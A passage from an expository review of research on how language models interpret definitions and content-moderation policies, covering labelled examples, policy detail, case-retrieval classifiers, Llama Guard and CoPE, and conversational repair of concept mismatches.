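Examples can correct a model's idea of a concept only if people, not the model itself, label them. Spangher and colleagues, who studied which concepts resist definition, added four examples to the definitions of 449 concepts, but the model applying the definition also labeled the examples. With two of the larger models, a second model's ability to recover the concept improved by only .006 bits on average, well within the noise. Only four concepts improved clearly with both models, about as many as chance would produce.

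Examples can also clarify awkward wording. Han and Kim added two examples to each criterion, one that satisfied it and one that violated it. Agreement between models from different companies then rose from a kappa of .78 to .85 on the negative English criteria, and from .51 to .56 with Korean criteria. The higher agreement shows that the models interpreted the criteria more similarly, but they could still have interpreted them incorrectly.

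Majumdar and colleagues compared written rules with past decisions as guides for classifying posts from Bluesky, a social media platform. They labeled 27 of 1,000 random posts as violations of Bluesky's policy. With the full policy in the prompt, Google's Gemini 3.5 found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 others, for an F1 score of .60, where 1 means finding every violation with no false alarms. With past decisions as examples instead of the policy, the score was .59, but the method took about three times as long and cost three times as much. One more correct detection would have raised the score by about .02, so the two approaches did equally well.

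Detailed rules were more useful than short category descriptions. They roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged, which brought two of the models closer to the human rate. Yet 95% to 96% of verdicts stayed the same as the level of detail changed. Most ordinary posts are harmless under any version of the policy, so a definition can remove a large share of false alarms while changing few verdicts overall.

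Some systems classify without a written definition. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) retrieves past cases similar to a new post and classifies the post by a vote among their labels. To change the policy, a moderator relabels the cases. In the best categories of one test set, this method found 90.1% of the violations, and 86.8% of the posts it flagged were violations. A moderator still needs some definition to label the cases, and must apply it consistently.

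Training can make a model more or less responsive to a definition. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to recognize fixed categories of unsafe content, scored .14 on the random Bluesky posts, compared with .44 for the model it was built from, and supplying the full policy did not close the gap. *CoPE* (2025) takes the opposite approach and trains a model on many policies that contradict one another about similar content. If the same post breaks one policy and complies with another, the model can't succeed by applying a single notion of harm. According to the paper, the resulting model follows clear policies precisely. It defines a clear policy as one that independent readers would apply with the same verdicts without conferring, so the claim doesn't cover policies whose wording people interpret differently.

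### Repairing a mismatch in conversation

People often discover such differences while working together and sort them out by talking. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) proposes designing AI systems to support this. In its example, a user asks for a poster that is more appealing to a five-year-old. The user has bold shapes and less text in mind, but the system produces bright colors and cartoons. The user could see which features the system had associated with "appealing" and add or reorder them, instead of asking for one new version after another. Ruth and Tom might do something similar by asking each other why a skateboard does or doesn't count as a vehicle.

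Subramonyam and colleagues illustrate their proposal but don't test it in an experiment, so we don't yet know whether it would bring a model's verdicts closer to the user's. They also don't assume that the interpretation a system displays reflects its internal state. A user could approve the displayed features and still get verdicts that don't follow them. Asking the system to classify a few edge cases before and after the conversation would show whether the repair had worked.
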